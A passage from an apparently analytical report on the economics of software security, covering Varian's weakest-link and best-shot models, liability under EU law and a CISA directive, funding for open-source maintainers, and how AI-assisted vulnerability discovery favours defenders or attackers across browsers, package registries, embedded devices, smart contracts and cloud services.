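Under this arrangement, the small vendor's net gain falls from 3.60 to 1.83. It may also be unable to pay. If it could pay only 3 before going bankrupt, it would stop at 2.64 units and reliability would be 0.93. A volunteer maintainer may be able to fix a flaw most easily, but the threat of damages is more likely to make them quit than fix it.

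### A standard of care for the weakest link

*Strict liability* makes a party pay for harm even if it was careful. Under the weakest-link rule, it can destroy cooperation. Suppose both vendors' costs are 1 and the small vendor must fully compensate the large one. The large vendor now gets 10 whether or not the system works, so it stops making an effort. The small vendor can't keep the system working alone, so it stops too, and the system always fails. Making the large vendor compensate the small one has the same result.

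Fines paid to the state avoid this problem but can lead to too much effort. If each vendor's fine equals the other's loss, each has 14 at stake. In the equilibrium that is best for them, each does 2.64 units of effort, more than the social optimum of 1.95. Excluding the fines, their combined net gain is 7.72, compared with 7.73 in the best equilibrium without liability.

Varian's solution is a *negligence rule*. A court sets a level of due care, here 1.95 units. A vendor that meets it owes nothing if the system fails, while one that falls short pays for the other's losses. If the large vendor meets the standard, the small vendor's net gain is 1.48 if it does the same. If the small vendor takes only the 1.39 units of care it would otherwise choose, it has a 25% chance of owing 10, and its net gain falls to −0.89. The large vendor also has reason to take care, because it gets no compensation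 for its losses if the small vendor has met the standard.

In a footnote, Varian says that many other equilibria remain and that the standard helps the parties settle on the best one. The number that remain in this example depends on how courts assign liability. If a careless vendor has to pay even when the other was careless too, each vendor is better off meeting the standard even if the other does not, and the equilibrium with no effort disappears. If the court excuses a careless vendor because the system would have failed anyway, both can go on doing nothing, and the standard helps only by giving them a level to coordinate on.

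The negligence rule also works under total effort and best shot, but the court must know how much care is optimal, and that amount changes as tools get cheaper. If both vendors' costs fall tenfold, the optimum rises from 1.95 units to 4.25. At those lower costs, each vendor would take 3.69 units of care without legal pressure, so a standard still set at 1.95 would have no effect.

### Who should move first

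Varian also considers vendors that act in turn, with the second seeing what the first did. Under total effort, when a unit of effort costs either vendor 1, a small vendor that goes first does nothing because it knows the large vendor will then do 2.30 units. Reliability is 0.90. If the large vendor goes first, it could do those 2.30 units and keep 6.70, but it does nothing because the small vendor will then do 1.39 units, which leaves the large vendor with 7.50. Reliability falls to 0.75. The large vendor would do the work itself only if a working system were worth about 15 or more to it.

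Reliability is therefore highest when the party with the *lower* benefit-cost ratio goes first. Going first means making a commitment, which can be to do nothing, much like curl's break from vulnerability reports in July 2026.

Order matters in the same way under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, either vendor can go first, because each knows the other will match its effort up to the level the less motivated vendor prefers. Both then do 1.39 units, and the worse equilibria disappear. A vendor that lets its partners see what it has done can make the group safer without doing more work than it would in the best equilibrium.

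### What European law asks of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act combines a reporting duty with something close to a standard of care. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, the companies that put a product on the market.

The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. According to the reporting page of the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products sold before it began and, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains, continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

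The remaining duties for manufacturers apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", test them regularly, fix flaws without delay and, where applicable, turn on automatic security updates by default. They must support a product for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. Of these duties, automatic updates probably improve the installation of patches the most, by making it closer to a best-shot problem.

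Products already on the market by that date are exempt from these remaining duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The exemption covers much of the old software that attackers may find easiest to exploit. It also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid large changes to old products, even changes that would make them safer.

A manufacturer that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Like Varian's level of due care, this gives companies a common level to aim for. On July 27, 2026, the Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance. In *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), Jones Day expects authorities to use this guidance to interpret the rules consistently. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source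 software*.

The Act exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not from the duty to fix flaws. In a weakest-link model, exempting them from that duty too could leave everyone who relies on them with whatever level of security those firms choose. The pressure on a small firm may still be weak, because an authority must consider a firm's size when setting a fine.

Open-source software is outside the Act if its developers make no money from it. The Act sets lighter duties for *stewards*, organizations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. The European Commission confirms that stewards face no fines. Their duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers already report through ENISA's *Single Reporting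 Platform (SRP)*, which stewards will use later.

In terms of Varian's sequential game, the Act lets unpaid maintainers move first and commit to doing nothing, so the companies that profit from the code have to act. This is the better order of moves when security depends on total effort. But the maintainers may still be able to do the work at the lowest cost, so the arrangement works best if the companies pay them.

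The Act also requires a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in someone else's component to share the fix with whoever maintains it. In the earlier example of 100 vendors using one library, a repair cost 40 and was worth 2 to each vendor. If all 100 had to make the repair separately, they would spend 4,000 on something worth 200 in total. Sharing the first fix could cut this to 40. But the maintainer could also receive many different patches for the same flaw, because the vendors all have to act quickly and may not know who else is working on it.

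The revised Product Liability Directive is closer to strict liability. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving negligence, and it covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Sistany points out that a record showing the manufacturer rated a flaw and chose not to fix it would be unusually good evidence in such a case. This kind of liability suits flaws that the manufacturer can fix alone. It does little about the losses vendors cause one another, because companies can't claim under the directive and have to rely on contracts or other law.

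### What a regulator can see

Sistany argues that vendors' reporting duties begin only when somebody exploits a flaw, because regulators can observe a break-in but not what a vendor's engineers knew. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, a vendor can find a serious flaw, ship the product anyway and tell nobody until an attack occurs. Sistany says the other European rules that cover vendors either apply only after harm occurs or require only a process for handling flaws.

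The Act itself goes further. From December 2027, it will ban manufacturers from releasing products with exploitable flaws they know about, even if nobody has attacked those flaws. A manufacturer that knows its product breaks the rules must correct it immediately or withdraw it. It must also keep records of the flaws it becomes aware of, and authorities can ask for the documents they need to check compliance. But the authorities have to know when to ask, and the manufacturer writes the records, so Sistany's point about visibility still holds.

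A duty to fix known flaws can also discourage vendors from looking for them, a worry that Sistany traces to Rescorla. Suppose a product has ten undiscovered flaws, each expected to cost the vendor 5 if left unfixed. Five would cost 2 each to fix and the other five 40 each, while a scan that finds all ten costs 1. Without the duty, the vendor scans, fixes the five cheap ones and comes out 14 ahead. If it must fix every flaw it finds, it would spend 211 on scanning and fixing to avoid losses of 50, so it doesn't scan and all ten flaws remain.

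AI can weaken this effect by making outsiders more likely to find the same flaws. If each unfixed flaw costs the vendor more than about 21 on average, scanning and fixing everything becomes worthwhile. A compliance specialist made a related objection to Sistany, that vendors will fix flaws early to avoid having to report an attack. Sistany accepts that this affects which flaws a vendor fixes first but doubts that it lets the vendor fix more before a release. The incentive to avoid reporting may also lead vendors to favor shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find over deep ones that would do more damage.

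The Act tries to prevent deliberate ignorance by requiring regular tests. But a vendor can run a weak test, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers don't have to search all their old products. Sistany offers a testable prediction that companies should find fewer flaws when a duty depends on their internal knowledge and there is no independent record of that knowledge. The Act could provide evidence from December 2027, and if manufacturers find as many flaws as before, the worry was exaggerated.

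### A directive with an independent record

One American rule does start a deadline when an organization identifies a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, 2026, to set how quickly federal agencies must install fixes. The directive sorts flaws by whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether the flaw gives them partial or total control.

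The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For the least urgent flaws, an agency can wait until the machine's next major upgrade or rebuild. Taking a machine off the internet can extend its deadline, and news of an attack can shorten it. In some cases, the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the fix.

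Sistany explains that the deadline is counted from when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws or when the agency records it on one of its machines, whichever comes first. This works because an earlier directive made agencies send vulnerability data to a shared dashboard, so an agency that stops looking for flaws leaves a visible gap. However, making the problem visible does not enforce the deadline. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that under the previous directive on exploited flaws, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing deadlines.

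With limited staff, it makes sense to fix exposed machines first, but this relies on those machines keeping intruders away from the inner ones. If an intruder gets past them, a network with many postponed fixes behaves much more like a weakest-link system. Sistany also worries that a deep design flaw on an unexposed machine will be ranked last for fixing. Because the ranking rules are public, attackers can work out where such flaws are likely to remain.

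No vendor sends a regulator comparable data about flaws in its unreleased products. Sistany suggests that an auditor, a certification program or a purchasing contract could provide an independent record. Contracts are probably the fastest option because the directive already tells agencies to review theirs. A large buyer could ask every supplier for its remediation coverage without waiting for a new law.

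### Paying for discovery, repair or the least able vendor

Funding can help where liability can't, because it doesn't require the party doing the work to have money. It should go to the step that limits the number of finished fixes. Suppose a project receives 100 valid reports a year and can fix 25. A grant that doubles the number of reports still produces 25 fixes, and the known flaws left unfixed each year rise from 75 to 175. If a fix takes 20 hours at $150 an hour, fixing the other 75 flaws in the original 100 reports would cost $225,000 a year.

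Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Its model credits are worth 25 times Anthropic's donations to open-source security organizations, so the project has put far more money into model use than into maintainers' time.

The early results suggest that maintainers' time was the limit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 says that open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 flaws of high or critical severity that the company had reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. A severe flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and many reports were too recent for a fix to be expected.

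In contrast, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the company total includes flaws of any severity and Anthropic does not say how many flaws the companies found. Still, they suggest that a grant for finding flaws leads to more repairs where an organization already has people to fix them.

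Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), to help maintainers sort and process reports, a later step than the one a free scan addresses. Patch the Planet goes further by supplying fixes. Maintainers accept most of its patches, but most of the flaws it has reported remain unfixed.

Under the weakest-link rule, the best use of money may be to help the least able vendor, as the earlier cost comparison showed. The form of payment also matters. In the two-vendor example with both unit costs at 1, the small vendor loses only 0.13 by moving to the optimum of 1.95 units, so a payment slightly above 0.13, conditional on reaching that level, would be enough to persuade it. A per-unit subsidy would have to cut its unit cost to 0.57 to get the same result, and would total 0.83, mostly for work it would have done anyway. The large vendor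 gains 0.51 from the move, so it would willingly fund the conditional payment but not the per-unit subsidy.

Free training can also lower costs for the least able vendors. OpenSSF (2026) published a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, which advises developers to start with simple prompts rather than wait for access to the best models. It recommends checking findings in a separate step and having a person review every AI-written patch. This helps a small team use a cheap tool, but the team still needs someone with time to review the patches. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway that calls for large-scale coordination of patching and sustained investment in automated repair. If automated repair tools also reduced the reviewing, they would help small teams more than another scanner would.

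### What early access can buy

Giving some defenders early access to a new model is another way to choose who moves first. Glasswing began with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. Their early work can protect many other organizations, which is the strongest argument for selective access under the best-shot rule. By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

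A possible drawback, based on Varian's result, is that a highly motivated vendor may leave the work to others if it moves first. Exclusive access to a tool that cuts the large vendor's costs tenfold can prevent this by giving it a reason to do the work. But if it expects the small vendor to get the same tool soon, it would do better to wait, keeping 9.75 instead of 9.44. A firm whose own customers are at risk may not want to wait, but one that relies on a shared component might.

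The value of the head start also depends on how soon attackers catch up. An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability after about 120 days. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day, releases a fix two weeks later, and automatic updates reach half the remaining machines every 27 days. On day 120, about 7% of machines are still vulnerable. If the defender instead finds the flaw on day 60, 31% are still vulnerable on day 120. If it finds the flaw on the first day but takes 90 days to release the fix, 46% are.

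Part of the head start is lost while a confirmed flaw waits in Anthropic's reporting queue, because a maintainer can't start work on it yet. Funding more people to check reports and release fixes could therefore make the head start more useful. Giving another company access would help less if its findings joined the same queue.

The organizations left out of early access include most small vendors, and hospitals and other users with old systems. They benefit from a partner's fix only once they install it, and attackers can learn from the fix in the meantime. Small vendors must still find the flaws in their own code, and under the weakest-link rule their products can limit the security of a system whose largest supplier had months of early access. Anthropic plans to add partners and has made its scanning tools available to qualifying customers on request. Extending access to a small vendor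 would do the most good if it came with someone to help with the repairs.

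## Which software ecosystems favor defenders

Mozilla could make good use of early access to the Mythos Preview model because it owns Firefox's code, employs people who can fix it and updates users' browsers automatically. A maker of factory controllers can use a comparable model a few months later, but may have no way to update the controllers it has already sold. Making flaws easier to find can therefore help defenders in one kind of software and attackers in another. An ecosystem *favors defenders* if it suffers less harm when flaws become easier for both sides to find.

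Five tests help to predict which side gains:

1. Does the party that finds a flaw also control the fix?
2. How many independent parties must act before users are safe?
3. How fast do updates install?
4. Can developers remove whole classes of flaw?
5. How far does one breach spread?

Who controls the fix, how many parties are involved and how quickly updates arrive determine how many of the flaws defenders find are fixed in deployed software before attackers can use them. Removing whole classes of flaws leaves fewer for anyone to find, and limiting the spread of a breach makes a missed flaw less damaging. The verdicts in the table are judgments based on the evidence that follows.

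| Ecosystem | Discovery | Repair | Installation | Which side gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally run cloud services | Total effort, mostly the provider's | Best shot | Best shot | Defenders, if one breach can't reach every customer |
| Browsers and phones with automatic updates | Total effort, mostly the vendor's | Best shot | Close to best shot, with delays from restarts and phone makers | Defenders, if fixes install within days |
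| Linux kernel and its distributions | Total effort | Best shot for the newest version, weakest link across older ones | Weakest link within each network | Unclear; defenders where a distributor backports fixes and installs them automatically |
| Package registries with many small maintainers | Total effort for popular packages, very little for others | Weakest link across the packages in a product | Weakest link across the products that use a package | Attackers, unless someone pays for repair |
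| Company-specific and legacy systems | The owner's effort alone | The owner's effort alone | Weakest link within the owner's network | Defenders for new software; attackers for old software, unless the owner isolates it |
| Embedded and industrial devices | Total effort | Weakest link across suppliers | Weakest link across device owners | Attackers, unless owners isolate the devices |
| Smart contracts | Total effort, with the code open to attackers | Best shot before launch, often impossible afterward | None before launch; users may have to move their money afterward | Defenders before launch, attackers afterward |

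### Vendors that search their own code

Companies that own the code seem to have gained the most from AI so far. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programs, grew only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than vendors' records since 2022.

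Browsers are the clearest example of software that favors defenders. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported only 41 of the April bugs. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

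These vendors also had people to do the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others tested fixes, sorted reports and managed releases. curl's security team has seven members, so it would have a much longer queue of repairs if it used the same model.

Chrome's developers have also become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported from outside. Lbath and colleagues calculate that the median time to fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, it was 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they come with a working test or describe more urgent flaws. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days, which is so far below these medians that it probably describes urgent cases.

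Mozilla acknowledges that it hasn't found all of Firefox's old flaws. A fall in the number of new flaws a vendor releases would be better evidence that it is getting ahead than a count of its fixes. Google's tools now check changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they kept more than 20 flaws from reaching users, but Google doesn't report how many they missed.

Even Chrome depends on more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. Google is moving them all to automatic updates, so that a fix to a component can get into Chrome without a Chrome developer having to notice it first. But the component's maintainer still has to write or accept the fix.

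### How quickly fixes reach machines

Owning the code doesn't help much if users keep running the old version. The studies mentioned earlier found that silent updates reached half the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. At those rates, 10% of the machines with silent updates and 22% of those with manual updates would still be vulnerable after 90 days. The studies date from 2009 and 2015, so today's best update services are probably faster. Updates can be much slower on company networks. In a 2019 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, a fix for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

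Google releases weekly security updates for Chrome and is testing two a week. Chrome downloads them in the background but applies them only when it restarts, and people put off restarting because it interrupts their work. Suppose fixes are ready at random times and users restart an average of five days after an update. A fix then waits an average of 3.5 days for the next weekly release and five days for a restart, or 8.5 days in total. Two releases a week would shorten this to 6.75 days, while keeping weekly releases but removing the need to restart would shorten it to 3.5.

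Google is therefore working on *dynamic patching*, which replaces parts of the browser while it runs. In the meantime, Chrome on a Mac now restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

Apple updates iPhones directly, but Google's fixes for Android often have to pass through another party, the phone's manufacturer, which adapts them to its own models. An Android phone can therefore have an up-to-date browser but an operating system that is months behind.

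Attackers appear to be concentrating on this delay. They exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about a report by the company's threat researchers. The researchers attribute the increase to attackers rapidly turning dangerous flaws into working attacks, rather than to a flood of flaws that vendors didn't know about. If they are right, a vendor may prevent more attacks by speeding up patch installation than by finding more flaws.

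### Fixes that never reach a release

Open-source developers usually fix a flaw first in the version they are working on, the "main branch", and backport the fix to released versions later, or sometimes not at all. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who looks for these *backport gaps*. Nisimi says a large-scale search has turned up results "in the thousands", including serious flaws in well-known projects.

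A backport gap is unusually easy to exploit. The flaw is in the current release, the fix that reveals it is public, and the fix's description often cites a security advisory number. Even users who install every update remain exposed, unlike in the patch gap discussed earlier, where users could install the fix once it came out.

In most of Nisimi's cases, the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw. Only they know which old versions they still support, so copying fixes to those versions tends to be manual work, and a small team may prefer to spend its time on features. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger the copying automatically, but nobody applies it, or the automation doesn't work.

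The Linux kernel has this problem on a large scale, because its developers maintain several versions at once and *distributions*, such as Debian and Red Hat, package it for users. If six versions need a fix and each has an independent 95% chance of getting it in time, the chance that all six do is only 74%. Each user runs only one version, so most are safe, but an attacker can look for those who aren't.

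AI should eventually help defenders more than attackers with this kind of flaw. A project can list every security fix it has made and every version it supports, so it can check every combination, whereas a search for unknown flaws has no definite end. Kernel maintainers have accepted PortGPT's backports, which suggests that AI can also do much of the copying. But someone still has to run the check before attackers do, and release the missing fixes.

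Linux users can also remove code they don't need. A distribution's kernel has to work on almost any computer, so a given machine never uses most of it. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, tailoring the kernel to a particular use removed 50 to 85% of the code open to attack. If the number of entry points fell by the same share, the earlier Blotto formula implies that a defender would benefit as much as from a budget two to nearly seven times as large.

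### When updating quickly is dangerous

Package registries are public collections of components that programmers download and build into their own software. The largest hold work by very many independent maintainers, some of whom have stopped answering reports of flaws. A product built from hundreds of packages needs every maintainer to fix the flaws in their package, and then its own developers have to adopt the new versions.

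Organizations often don't install available fixes. Orca Security found that 46% of the organizations it studied were still exposed to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and a fix has existed for years, so getting better at finding flaws would not protect these organizations from it.

But adopting new versions immediately is also risky. In the ShaiHulud 2.0 attack, malicious code spread through 796 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Together, those packages had more than 20 million downloads a week. Orca Security counted 14,000 exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 487 organizations. According to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, half of organizations use some packages within a day of their release, which leaves almost no time to notice malicious releases.

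A company could guard against malicious releases by waiting a few days before installing each new version. This works if other users install the version first and discover the problem, so the company is free riding on them. If every company waited, a malicious release could go unnoticed until they all installed it. A registry could solve this by scanning every release before publishing it, because one competent scan would protect everyone. It could then publish security fixes quickly, but it would have to check them just as carefully, since an attacker can label a malicious release as a security fix.

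Registries can do more about malicious packages than about ordinary flaws. A registry can remove a malicious release for everyone at once, but it usually can't repair a flaw in a package whose maintainer has left.

### New, old and embedded software

An April 2026 forecast on Schneier on Security divides software by type. It is most optimistic about new software, including "instant software", which an AI writes for one person or organization and the user may soon delete. Developers can search new code for flaws before anyone uses it. Attackers usually can't get a copy of instant software to study, and each program is different, so an attack on one may not work on others.

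That diversity may be smaller than it looks, because programs written by the same AI model can contain the same mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models wrote three versions of each program, and the three together gave only 43% of the benefit of independent versions. Instant programs may also end up in shared libraries, where attackers can download and study them, or stay on a company's network for years after everyone has forgotten how they work.

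Access to source code helps attackers find flaws, but who can repair and update the software seems to matter more. Schneier expects open-source software to attract the most attacks because of that access. Yet Firefox and most of Chrome are open source, and both have gained more from AI than many closed products. Keeping source code secret also protects software less than it used to, as Mythos Preview showed when it attacked Windows without the source code.

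Unlike new software, old company software favors attackers, even though one organization owns both. The trailing-edge organizations described earlier may own an ordering system whose programmers have retired. An AI scanner can list the system's flaws, but perhaps nobody knows what fixing them would break. Schneier suggests testing updates on an AI-generated copy of the system first. This would help if the copy behaved like the original, but that is hardest to check when nobody understands the system.

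Some customers can't legally repair their software. Schneier points out that vendors control when most security updates appear, so letting customers' AI tools repair software would require different license agreements. Customers could then make repairs without waiting for the vendor, but each might end up with a slightly different program, and it is unclear who would be liable if a customer's repair failed.

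Embedded devices, such as cameras, cars and the controllers in power plants, are in the worst position. Schneier notes that their software tends to be lower quality, that many have no security team behind them, and that some cannot accept updates at all. A fix may have to pass from the maker of a component to the maker of the device, and then to an owner who may have forgotten that the device contains software. A plant may also have to stop production to install the fix.

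These devices also stay in use after support ends. A controller that runs for 15 years but gets updates for only the first five goes without fixes for the last ten. Each flaw that AI finds after updates end helps only attackers, unless the owner can replace the device or cut it off from the internet. Governments recommend isolating such devices, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of how much isolation helps.

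### Smart contracts before and after launch

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Anyone can usually read its code, its developers often can't change it after launch, and a thief can take the money within minutes. Herley pointed out that stolen bank funds are hard to move out of reach, but a blockchain has no bank that can reverse the payment.

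Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, estimate that an attacker who searches such contracts with AI breaks even if a flaw is worth $6,000, while a defender needs one worth $60,000. A difference of this size would arise if the attacker kept all the money but the defender received a 10% bounty. For example, if one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and each scan costs $6, finding a flaw costs $6,000 on average. The attacker recovers that cost if the flawed contract holds $6,000, but the defender needs it to hold $60,000.

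The tenfold difference would disappear if the contract's owner did the scanning. If a contract has a 0.1% chance of losing everything, a scan that costs the owner $6 is worthwhile once the contract holds $6,000, which is also the thief's threshold. The difference comes from relying on outsiders who receive only part of what they save. Larger bounties would narrow it, and owners who scanned their own contracts before launch would rely less on outsiders.

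Timing matters as much as cost. In Gervais and Zhou's simulations, an agent that searched immediately succeeded 86 to 89% of the time, but only 6 to 21% of the time after a week's delay. A yearly audit would therefore do little to protect a contract already running.

Profit margins were still thin in late 2025. Anthropic had two AI agents search for unknown flaws in contracts on a simulated blockchain. Each found two flaws, together worth $3,694. The agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 spent $3,476 on the model, leaving a profit of $218. If the model cost a tenth as much, the profit would be about $3,350, even if the agent got no better at finding flaws.

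More recent models are better at stealing from smart contracts than at identifying what is wrong with them. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests agents on 541 real cases. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 36% for detecting flaws and 45% for exploiting them on cases from before its training data ended. On later cases, which it can't have memorized, detection fell to 21% but exploitation only to 39%. The scores for different tasks may not be strictly comparable, but an attacker only has to get the money out, while a defender has to understand the flaw well enough to remove it.

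The agents in this benchmark often spent a long time working out a flaw without taking anything. Once a small test payment succeeded, they took nearly all the money within their next few steps. A limit on withdrawals would give the owner time to respond. If a contract holds $1 million, allows withdrawals of $50,000 an hour and takes three hours to pause, the owner loses $150,000 instead of everything. But pausing the contract requires a key, and an attacker who steals it may be able to block everyone's withdrawals.

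### Removing the weakest link

Some defenses help without anyone having to find individual flaws. In older programming languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and attackers can often use this to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check for most of these mistakes automatically. This turns part of a weakest-link problem, in which one careless C programmer can endanger everyone, into a best-shot problem, because the people who built the language have done much of the checking for all its users.

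Android has the strongest evidence for this approach. Lbath and colleagues report that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as its developers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. The share could also have fallen because other flaws became more common, but if the number of other flaws stayed constant, the number of memory-safety flaws fell by more than 92%.

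*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Android's developers have found one such flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and they fixed it before release. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. Even if five more flaws remain undiscovered, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, less than 1/800 of the rate for C and C++.

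The earlier product had 200 components, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of letting an intruder in. If memory errors account for 70% of that chance and safer languages remove them, the product's yearly risk falls from 18% to about 6%. Rust doesn't stop a programmer from giving the wrong person access to a file, though, and about 4% of Android's Rust code sits in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can do things that Rust normally forbids.

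Existing code is the larger obstacle. Most of Chrome is still in C++, and Lbath and colleagues found no AI translation from C to safe Rust longer than a few thousand lines. Google is therefore first replacing the parts that have had the most flaws, such as the code that reads images and fonts, and adding protections to the remaining C++.

Isolation limits the harm from remaining flaws. Modern browsers run each web page in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that can't freely read the user's files, so an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over the computer. Chrome also keeps different websites in separate processes. According to Lbath and colleagues, this separation addresses 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018, and reports of such flaws then fell from nine to two in six months.

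Mozilla saw isolation work against an AI attacker. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with the templates the browser uses to build its internal objects. Mozilla locked those templates instead of fixing each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found that the AI had tried this route many times and failed every time.

But a barrier is also software and can have flaws. The same AI searches found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox, including one through a mistake in the code that checks data from an isolated component. An attacker who finds such a mistake can combine it with a flaw in any component behind that barrier, so defenders should check the barriers for flaws first.

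A machine-checked proof goes further than a search because it can rule out a type of flaw for every input it covers, including inputs nobody has thought of testing. A better model then won't help an attacker find that type of flaw there. In October 2026, Anthropic published AI-written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They show that the program won't crash from 239 starting points, about two per library, but only for inputs up to a fixed size. They also don't show that a library does what its users want. Lbath and colleagues note that systems with proofs have mostly failed where they connect to code without proofs.

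### When everyone depends on one provider

A cloud service does well on almost every test. The provider can search its own code for flaws, repair them and update its own computers without waiting for customers to act. It can also replace an old component everywhere at once. But a serious mistake by the provider may harm every customer.

Email shows both the benefit and the risk of relying on a cloud provider for security. In early 2021, attackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange mail servers that organizations ran themselves, and many owners were slow to install the fix. Microsoft's cloud email service was not affected. In 2023, however, spies stole a signing key that the cloud service used to verify users and read email at about 25 organizations. Those organizations could not have prevented this by installing updates.

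Suppose 100 companies run their own mail servers, each with an independent 5% chance of a break-in every year, and each break-in costs $1 million. They lose $5 million a year on average, and almost never more than $15 million. If they all move to one provider with a 1% chance of a total breach each year, their average loss falls to $1 million a year, but in one year out of a hundred they lose $100 million together.

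The provider also attracts stronger attackers, since one successful attack is worth 100 times as much. If this raises the provider's yearly risk to 5%, the average loss is the same as with separate servers, but the worst year is far worse. The damage may also grow faster than the number of victims. A hospital that loses its systems can send patients to its neighbors, but not if all the hospitals in the city use the same provider.

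Companies that run separate servers can still be compromised together, as the Exchange attacks showed. If all 100 companies use the same software and update it slowly, one flaw can expose most of them. They then have the shared risk of a central provider without its fast fixes. A company that can't maintain its own server is therefore usually better off moving to the provider, especially when attackers can build exploits within hours.

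Automatic updates create a similar risk even when the software runs on customers' own machines. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. An attacker who controlled such an update system could do much more damage, because the machines would install the malicious code automatically.

Providers can limit the damage from a single breach by dividing their customers into groups with separate keys and administrators. With 20 equal groups, a stolen key exposes 5% of customers, and an attacker who wants the rest has to steal 19 more keys without being noticed. The groups still run the same code, so one software flaw could expose them all. Providers can also update one group at a time and use the fastest schedule only for flaws that attackers can already exploit. Important customers such as hospitals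 could keep a simple backup system that doesn't depend on the provider.

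## What experiments and public records show

The conclusions about different kinds of software depend on vendors and attackers behaving roughly as modeled. Varian, for example, assumed that vendors under the weakest-link rule would settle on the best available equilibrium. Economists have tested that assumption in laboratory experiments, and public records from 2026 allow a rougher test of how well the models fit real software.

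### Pairs who take turns

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had pairs of people contribute to a shared good under each of the three rules. Theory predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, players' choices strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when they moved in turn, but showed only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal when they chose simultaneously by sealed bid. This fits Varian's sequential model, in which a vendor that goes first under the weakest-link rule can count on the other to match its effort. Players who choose simultaneously have to guess how much effort the other will make.

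### What happens in larger groups

Guessing gets harder as the group grows. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design and reanalyzes the results.

Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played several rounds without talking to one another. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

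0.60 + 0.20 × the group's lowest effort − 0.10 × the player's own effort.

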